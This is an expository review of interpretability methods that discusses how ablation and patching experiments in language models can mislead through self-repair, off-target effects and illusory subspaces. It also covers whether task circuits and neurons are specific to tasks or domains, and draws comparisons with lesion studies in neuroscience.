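An experiment supports a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold. When researchers patch an attention head and the model's answer changes, they usually assume that the patch did not switch on another mechanism that is normally idle. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state such assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome.

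They audited ten well-known papers, including those on ACDC and the indirect-object circuit. They coded each one in four ways:

- The claim in the abstract. Two papers made an explicit causal claim and eight an implicit one. None named the reasoning that would justify it.
- Assumptions in the main text. None had a section devoted to them, six discussed them in part and four did not state them.
- Attempts to prove the assumptions wrong. None ran a full test, three checked how sensitive their results were and seven did neither.
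- Use of scores. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. Three did so with caveats, and two kept scores and assumptions apart. Both of those were about how such scores can mislead.

The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no sections on assumptions. But they had read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could hardly have found such a section in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

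Lin and Liu seem harsh in coding Wang and colleagues' paper as having no test that could have proved its assumptions wrong, and in criticizing it for ignoring parallel mechanisms. The completeness criterion is meant to detect them, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of that test. But Lin and Liu are right that a good score needs interpretation, and with a list of assumptions, readers would have seen at once which ones the circuit had failed to meet.

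### What a circuit can pass without being specific

Of the four claims about a module, these tests are best at establishing involvement. If the indirect-object circuit had nothing to do with choosing the name, its better-than-random faithfulness and the damage from removing it would be hard to explain. Claims about role get some support, mostly from causal scrubbing and extra experiments like the one on copying names. The tests do not address origin, since they apply to a finished model and would give the same results however training had produced it.

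Faithfulness, completeness and minimality have almost no bearing on specificity. F(C) is an average over sentences for one task, and the formulas for the three tests include no other task. A part that the model needs for every task would therefore pass all three. The first MLP block in GPT-2 small may be such a part. Wang and colleagues found that it was the only MLP block whose removal on its own seriously harmed performance on the task, but this does not show that the block is dedicated to identifying indirect objects.

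Even the tiny circuit for quotation marks may share its parts with other circuits. Its two neurons and the channels in its attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. To find out what else depends on those parts, researchers would have to remove them and test the model on other tasks.

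## Why can removing a part give a misleading result?

Removing a part shows how the rest of a system behaves without it, which can be a poor guide to what the part was doing. Other parts may take over its work, as when a colleague covers for a sick accountant and the accounts look the same as ever. The removal may also damage something else, as when the lights go out because a builder knocking down a wall has cut a cable. Both can happen when researchers silence an area of a brain or remove an attention head from a language model.

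### When other parts compensate

When researchers remove the name mover heads from GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John, backup heads copy the name instead. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and could teach it not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

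Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers remove the layer and let every later layer respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

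Later layers were compensating for the removed layer. For example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and in ordinary text. They define self-repair as

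change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at this drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time from Pythia-1B, a small open model, while it processed a million tokens of its training data. They found partial self-repair for many heads, and similar results in other models. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model gave the right token a higher score without the head than with it.

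Some of this repair happens without any other part taking over. Before a model turns the residual stream into scores, called logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the remaining 14.5 grows by 2%, the new logit is 14.79, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21, not 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough.

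Repair can also come from a later part that normally cancels some of the head's effect. If a head raises a score by 1 and a later part responds by lowering it by 0.7, removing the head also removes the response, and the score falls by only 0.3. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that such opposition is common even in intact models. They compared the directions in which neighbouring layers push the residual stream, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The average was about −0.2 in five of seven families of open models. When the researchers changed how strongly a layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it probably does not explain the backup heads there.

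The name "backup head" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so they are not just spares. One possible explanation is that many heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done, and the later ones act only if that signal is missing. Heads that find repeated sequences do not seem to be replaceable in this way, so this explanation cannot cover every head.

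Brains compensate too. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied an area on both sides of the mouse brain whose activity, while the mouse waits to move, predicts which movement it will make. When they briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes from this contrast that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other.

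Silencing only one side could have suggested that the area hardly matters. Removing both parts together is the natural control, but two removals will usually do more harm than one even if neither part compensates for the other. A combined loss well above the sum of the separate losses is stronger evidence of compensation. If removing A lowers performance by 5 percentage points, removing B lowers it by 5 and removing both lowers it by 60, each part probably compensated when only the other was removed, so the single removals understated the importance of both.

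Even this result does not show whether B changed its function when A was removed or had been doing the same job all along. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* leaves both possibilities open. When researchers silenced either of two areas that control the forelimb, mice could still tell stimuli apart during a delay. When the mice later had to respond, silencing both areas did more harm than silencing one.

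Testing combined removals soon becomes impractical in a language model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect takes much less computation, and a large gap shows where to try combined removals. However, this comparison works only for parts that act on the output directly, so it would miss compensation for a head that only passes information to other heads.

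Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few attention heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. The risk of missing a head is greater for borderline heads, and for narrow tasks on which the repair happens to be complete.

### When removal disturbs other parts

The opposite mistake is to treat a part as necessary for a task because its removal upset something else. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes a case that the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky and his colleagues found by accident. They had trained rats to press a lever in a particular pattern. When they injected a drug into part of the motor cortex to shut off neurons there temporarily, the rats could no longer do it. During one injection, Ölveczky damaged a rat's motor cortex, and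 he then used a toxin to destroy that part of it permanently. Ten days later, the rat could do the task.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, followed this up in rats and zebra finches. When they silenced Nif, a finch brain area that sends signals to other areas involved in singing, the birds' courtship song immediately deteriorated. Yet finches recover their song without treatment after permanent damage to Nif. If Nif stored the song, destroying it should do at least as much lasting harm as silencing it temporarily. Otchy and colleagues argue that sudden silencing disrupts areas further along the pathway, which can function without Nif once they recover.

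Permanent damage can mislead as well, because the brain has time to reorganize. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that finches need for singing. The birds sang badly for about two months and then recovered, although activity in the circuit had only partly returned to normal. So recovery does not prove that the silenced neurons were unimportant before the damage. Researchers tend to overestimate an area's importance when they silence it temporarily and underestimate it when they damage it permanently, so using both methods is more informative than using either alone.

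The same caution applies to the patient who saw faces droop when a current passed through his fusiform gyrus. The current might have disturbed connected areas as well as the one under the electrodes. Stimulating nearby electrodes had no such effect, which makes a general disturbance unlikely but doesn't rule out one in areas connected to that particular spot. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing even one small patch of cortex has mixed effects on the surrounding network.

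In a language model, researchers can confine a removal to exactly one head. But later parts still have to process whatever the researchers put in its place, and each kind of replacement can cause its own trouble:

- Zeros. Besides being abnormal for many parts, they can greatly change the size of the residual stream. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, zeros made the LayerNorm divisor shrink on every token they tested. In another, using zeros sometimes raised the score of the right token even though the head had been helping.
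- An average. If a head outputs either 1 or −1, its average is 0, which it never outputs. Averages also preserve whatever is the same in every input, so they remove less information than zeros.
- Resampling, which uses the part's output on another input. This is a value the part really produces, but it may conflict with the rest of the text.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example of such a conflict. The task was to identify which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the activity throughout the model with averages, the model's accuracy was about one third, the same as random guessing. When they used activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%. Both methods removed the information about the original athlete, but the second also added information that favored a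 wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues also retested the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. With other reasonable methods, the score ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit, to above 100%, meaning its logit difference was larger than the full model's.

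| Choice of method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of the whole outputs of heads | Much higher |
| Use resampling instead of averages | Lower, though not clearly so for single connections |
| Ignore the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when calculating the replacement | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

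The last choice is whether to average the logit differences before computing a score, or to score each sentence and then average the scores. The experiment is the same either way. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives a score of 100%. The second method gives scores of 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method gives 100% only because the circuit's errors cancel out. In the real circuit, scores also varied widely between sentences, so it matches the model much better on average than on many individual sentences.

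Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads at particular words, so the fairest test replaces everything except those connections at those words. Miller and colleagues found a median score well above 100% on this test. That result counts against the claim that the heads closely reproduce the model's behaviour, though it doesn't suggest that they are irrelevant.

The method of removal can also change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries each letter's position to an attention head. Replacing this information with zeros destroys it, so the connection seems necessary. Resampling, which replaces it with the same information from another sequence, has no effect because the positions are the same in every sequence.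 Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

This confusion affected how researchers judged automated searches. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on compiled models, and all three seemed to miss some of the correct connections. But the searches used resampling or an approximation to it, while the list of correct connections was for replacement with zeros. Miller and colleagues used the list for resampling instead, and adapted the other two methods to search for connections as ACDC does. All three methods then found the circuits perfectly.

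Replacing a part's output in several ways is a useful control if researchers work out why the results differ. If the part matters only when they replace its output with zeros, they may have disturbed later parts or removed something that every input needs. A result that holds for every method is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

Another control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same kind, preferably from the same layers, and check whether this does as much harm as removing the supposed circuit. Shi and colleagues used this kind of matched random control, as did Li and Subramani. It can show that a model breaks down whenever it loses that many parts. It might not have revealed the problem in the finches, because an equally large area elsewhere in the brain might have no connection to singing.

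### When an intervention opens a new route

Interventions on a model can mislead because they can change its behaviour through a route that it does not normally use. Such a change shows that the route can affect the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole part, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A direction is a combination of neurons, such as the sum of two neurons' activities. Researchers look for directions because models often seem to spread a piece of information over many neurons.

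A part of a model might have only two neurons. The first is 1 when Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 when John's does, but no later part uses it. Later parts do use the second neuron, but it is always 0. The part's activity is therefore (1, 0) when Mary comes first and (−1, 0) when John does. Copying the value of either neuron, or both, from one sentence to the other has no effect on the model's answer.

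Now suppose a researcher patches the sum of the two neurons from the sentence with Mary first into the one with John first. This changes the sum but not the difference between the neurons.

- The sum has to be 1, as it is in (1, 0).
- The difference, the first neuron minus the second, has to stay at −1, as it is in (−1, 0).

The only activity that meets both conditions is (0, 1). The patch therefore changes the second neuron, which was always 0, to 1, and the model's answer can change. Before the patch, the first neuron carried the information about whose name came first but didn't affect the answer. The patch let that information affect the answer through the second neuron, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to keep track of whose name came first.

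Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP block between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the name movers that respond to this signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block. Makelov and colleagues then ran an automated search in the block for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places, and ran the same search on the residual stream, which does carry the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

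| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected portion | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, the disconnected portion is whatever cannot affect the block's output. It can be large because the block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers in the residual stream. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever the name movers could not read. Removing the disconnected portion made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

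Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test that removes the disconnected portion can reject a good direction. Their counterexample is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had also used. For an input x, its three neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Both sides agree that the third neuron carries the input to the output. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But if researchers first remove the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, the patch raises the output only to 1.8. The patch has lost 80% of its effect, so the test would wrongly reject the direction.

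The counterexample shows that this test is not decisive on its own. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with the whole block. In the small network, copying all three neurons changes the output from 1 to 5, whereas copying the activity of the whole MLP block did not move GPT-2's answer in the intended direction. The block may contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, partly because they could find an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

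Wu and colleagues also think the effect in the MLP block was too small to matter, because the patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts often share a job, so a part is important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" because they think the patch reveals how the network's activity is arranged. Both sides can be right if the claim is only that the direction can influence the answer. A claim that GPT-2 normally uses the block to keep track of the names needs more evidence, and the result for the whole block is evidence against it.

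*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a loosely similar case in mice, from a study by Trouche and colleagues. The researchers labelled cells in the hippocampus that had been active in a place where the mice had received cocaine. When they silenced these cells, another, previously quiet group became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. The newly active cells may also have contributed to this change, by giving the mice a different map of the same surroundings. Anyone who saw only the change in behaviour might attribute it entirely to the loss of the silenced cells.

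Automated searches for directions need an especially strict control, because they can find a direction that works for the wrong reason. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether language models explaining an answer use information about what influenced it. Each question came with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the expert had chosen, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction.

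Eftekharizadeh then repeated the search with scrambled labels, so that the new direction could not represent the expert's choice. This direction still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the information that the original direction was supposed to carry, and testing the random direction alone would not have shown this. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not show that the model uses the information, since the model might use it in a way that nobody tested.

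## Is a circuit specific to its task?

A circuit can pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency even if the model uses most of the circuit's parts for every task. If one MLP block turns the words of a prompt into a form that all the later layers need, a researcher studying addition and a researcher studying capital cities would both be right to include that block in their circuits.

Real models seem to have many such parts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five models for the circuits behind ten tasks, from making verbs agree with their subjects to naming capital cities. Every circuit included every MLP block. Different tasks can also use the same attention heads. Merullo and colleagues, as cited by Li and Subramani, studied GPT-2 medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They found that its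 circuit for sentences about Mary and John shares 78% of its heads with its circuit for questions about the colours of objects.

### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani remove each task's circuit, test the model on every task and summarize the results as a specificity gap. Let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy that the model loses on task A when researchers ablate the circuit for task B. Then

gap for A = Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over all the other tasks B.

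If the gap is zero, losing another task's circuit harms performance on task A as much as losing A's own circuit. The percentage points in this table are invented.

| Circuit removed | Loss on addition | Loss on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 | 20 |
| Capitals | 15 | 50 |

With only two tasks, no averaging is needed, and the gap is 60 − 15 = 45 points for addition and 50 − 20 = 30 points for capitals.

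The first row alone doesn't show that the addition circuit is specific to addition. Removing that circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and the capitals score by only 20, but addition might be the more fragile task. If removing the capitals circuit also lowered the addition score by 60 points, the first row would be unchanged, but the gap for addition would be zero.

A positive gap for one task could still mean that its circuit is bigger or more important in general. Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and the capitals score by 40, while removing the capitals circuit lowers them by only 15 and 10 points, respectively. The gap for addition is again 60 − 15 = 45 points, but the gap for capitals is 10 − 40 = −30.

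Positive gaps for both tasks rule out this explanation, and they are the neural-network equivalent of a double dissociation. The two "patients" are copies of the same model with different circuits removed, and each does worse than the other on the task whose circuit it lost. As with real patients, this pattern does not prove that the two tasks use separate parts.

A gap of zero can mislead too. If the model scores 90% on addition and removing either circuit brings it down to 0%, the gap is zero, but one circuit may still matter more to addition than the other. Removing only part of each circuit might reveal a difference.

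### Early searches for specialized parts

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early example from image recognition. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues reported on convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images, that had learned to recognize both faces and objects. The networks had developed a separate subnetwork for each, although nobody had built this division in. Psychologists had inferred a similar division in people from C.K. and patients with prosopagnosia.

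*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied a brain-imaging method to language models. Neuroscientists find the areas of a person's brain that handle language by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. The researchers gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the numbers in the residual stream that differed most between the two.

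They then ablated the top 1% of these units in ten models. Afterwards, one Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they removed the same number of random units instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Scores on three sets of language tests also fell much further without the selected units than without random ones.

The random control shows that the selected units matter more than most, but units that every task needs would also pass it. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that they did not find the dissociation between language and thought that neuroscientists report in people. A language model receives every task in words, so a model that can no longer understand sentences fails at every task.

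They also looked for units specialized for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. They looked for units specialized for thinking about other minds by comparing stories about people with false beliefs to stories about outdated photographs. Removing the reasoning units had the expected effects in only three of ten models, and removing the units for other minds did so in only four of ten.

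Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language units are specific to language. A few neurons in large models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for big differences in activity is likely to select these neurons, and setting them to zero could wreck a model regardless of their function. Even storing their values less precisely can be disastrous. Comparing the language units with random units does not answer this objection, because a random sample would rarely include any of these neurons.

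Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for ten tasks. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as giving the plural of an invented word. The other five were about using language to reason or recall facts, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. They used two measures. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs another task when run alone, on a scale where 1 matches the full model.

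| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks about form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two tasks about use | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit runs |

Circuits for two tasks about the form of language shared hardly more connections than circuits for unrelated tasks, which gives little support to the idea of a single network for form. Cross-task faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task performs another, better separates the tasks about form from the others. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five tasks about form fell into one cluster.

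Even within a group, though, one task's circuit typically recovered only about an eighth of the model's performance on another. A circuit can fail at a new task because it lacks one crucial part, even if it contains everything else the task needs, so this low recovery doesn't show that each circuit is specific to its own task. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, but researchers have to remove the circuit to find out whether that task needs it.

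### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani did this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing sentences about Mary and John, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. They scored the parts using both integrated gradients, which is one of the newer versions of attribution patching, and relevance patching, which uses different rules to trace the answer back through the network. They then set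 each circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same share, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |

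The circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred across examples but were barely specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients, removing a task's circuit did far more harm than removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts. The difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy, so these circuits easily pass a test of necessity. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm. With relevance patching, the gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's averaged 5.4 points. Nearly all of that came from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points, while in the other three models it was close to zero.

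Different tasks had nearly the same circuit. Gemma 2 has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits had about 24 parts, almost all of them MLP blocks. A search using integrated gradients found identical circuits in Gemma 2 for evaluating logical expressions and for completing sentences about Mary and John. Removing this shared circuit leaves hardly any working MLP blocks, which would probably ruin the model's performance on any task.

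Li and Subramani therefore also compared circuits in pairs and removed only the parts that one circuit had and the other lacked. This is a fairer test because it leaves the shared parts in place. The addition circuit's distinct parts were fairly specific, since removing them reduced the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, removing the distinct parts harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

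All six circuits in one Llama model shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the content relevant to each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in sentences about Mary and John. This head may do the same job in every task, which would make it specialized for an operation but not for a task.

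These findings apply less directly to the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their circuit. But the parts that belonged to only one circuit of a pair included many attention heads, and they were mostly not specific either.

The neuron circuits had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Removing a task's own circuit did much more harm than removing another task's. But in a typical case, about 96% of the neurons that mattered most for one example were not in the task's circuit, which contained only the few neurons that recurred across examples. Removing these neurons usually hurt the model, but they fall far short of fully explaining how it does the task.

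Sentences about Mary and John were an exception, because removing the neuron circuit for them left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated further in one Gemma model using "features", patterns of activity that a separate network learns to pick out. Removing the 256 features that recurred across these sentences again did no harm. Removing each sentence's own top 10% of features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one sentence to the next. However, the second removal was also much larger, at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, so the difference in results may partly reflect how many features were removed.

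The search method affected the results more than the task did. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods produced for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks. Someone who claims that the circuit for addition is specific to addition therefore has to say how they found it.

### Circuits for four domains

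Han and colleagues looked for specificity to a whole domain instead of a single task. They used 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. The language tasks were mostly about grammar. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical reasoning tasks included questions such as whether an iron chain floats, and the social reasoning tasks included questions about what people feel or believe. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, which made them much larger than Li and Subramani's.

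Every problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by attribution patching between the two versions and added up its scores over all problems in a task. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

They then tested these neurons on a different task. They ran the model on the original version of a problem but set the selected neurons to their values from the alternative version. For example, while the model evaluated a piece of code, they might change the neurons that mattered most for adding two numbers to their values from an alternative version of the code.

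This lowered accuracy on average by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The second column of figures shows how much a domain's neurons affected tasks in other domains, and the third shows how much accuracy in that domain fell when Han and colleagues replaced the activity of other domains' neurons.

| Domain | Its neurons, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
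|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20 tasks) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (8 tasks) | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning (9 tasks) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9 tasks) | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The specificity gap for each domain, the first column minus the last, is about 30 points for formal reasoning, 20 for language, 12 for physical reasoning and 4 for social reasoning. The evidence for social reasoning is weak, because differences at least as large as those in its row would turn up about 7% and 15% of the time even if neurons for social reasoning were no more specific than others.

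The overall figure of 25.9 points also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the pairs of tasks within a domain. Several of these tasks are closely related, such as addition in digits and the same kind of addition in words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points, still about eight times the average loss outside it.

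Han and colleagues also compared the sets of neurons directly. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If two sets of equal size overlap by 12.9%, each contains about 23% of the other's neurons, so even within a domain, most of the top neurons for one task were not among the top neurons for another. Still, a program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

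One example resembles a double dissociation in patients. Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons removed, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. With its physical reasoning neurons removed, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This illustration is not much evidence by itself, because they asked a single question and removed many more neurons than in the main experiment.

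Han and colleagues' model still did well at physics without its language neurons, which is surprising because AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language units could not do anything. But AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units that respond to sentences of any kind, while most of Han and colleagues' language neurons distinguish one grammatical form from another, as when "the key" requires "is" and "the keys" requires "are". A model can lose track of singular and plural and still understand a physics question about rubber bands.

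### Could the domains come from the wording?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these words could produce the same four groups without doing any reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this possibility first with GPT-2 small. On the language tasks, GPT-2 small got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time. On formal, physical and social reasoning, it did so 3%, 5% and 9% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both versions, although their correct answers differ. Its neurons showed a weak division by domain, nearly all of it due to language. Without the language tasks, the evidence for any division was borderline.

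This result counts against the idea that the problems alone produce the four groups in any model. It is less informative about why the large models differ. GPT-2 small is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than those models, and if it cannot tell two versions of a problem apart, there may be no reasoning for the method to find. A model of their size that had not learned the tasks would be a closer comparison.

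In the second, more direct test, Han and colleagues measured the similarity between each pair of tasks' prompts in four ways. They then had the same program sort the tasks by this similarity instead of by neurons.

| Basis for sorting | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Overlap of neurons | 0.78 |
| Similarity of whole sentences | 0.39 |
| Similarity of word meanings | 0.36 |
| Words in common | 0.12 |
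| A model's own representation of the input tokens | 0.04 |

Wording therefore explains only part of the grouping. Tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This held for all four measures, though the effect of domain was weakest after allowing for the similarity of whole sentences.

Prompt layout is another possible influence. Seven of the nine physical tasks gave two solved examples before the real question, compared with three of the nine social tasks. A measure of sentence meaning may capture only part of what such prompts have in common. Giving all 46 tasks the same layout would be a better control.

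### How far the two studies agree

Han and colleagues conclude that language models have a modular organization like the brain's, while Li and Subramani conclude that neither of their main kinds of circuit is both consistent and specific. Despite these different conclusions, both studies found that the neurons with the highest scores for a task mattered much more to that task, or to similar ones, than to unrelated tasks.

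Both also found that this specificity fades as the circuit grows. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the gap with integrated gradients fell from 29.4 points to 18.1. When Han and colleagues expanded the set from the top 0.1% to the top 5% in one model, the loss on tasks in the same domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but the loss on other tasks rose from about 2 to nearly 17. The strongest neurons seem to be the most specialized, and a larger circuit also includes parts that many tasks use.

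The studies do not conflict over heads and MLP blocks, because Han and colleagues tested only neurons. A block can be useful to every task even if each task relies on different neurons inside it.

They also combined examples differently. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over a whole task, so a neuron could reach the top 0.1% by mattering a little to every problem or a great deal to a few. They did not report which was more common. Li and Subramani's results suggest that any one problem may rely mostly on neurons outside the task's recurring set. This may depend on the task, though. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for the units that respond most to each of 67 features of English grammar, and found that the models consistently used the same units across sentences with the same feature.

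The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Li and Subramani set neurons to zero, and using averages instead made the gaps for neurons somewhat larger. Han and colleagues used values from a problem with a different answer, which can push the model toward that answer. They repeated the experiment in one model with averages and zeros. The table shows the points lost on other tasks in the same domain.

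| Domain | Values from the alternative problem | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

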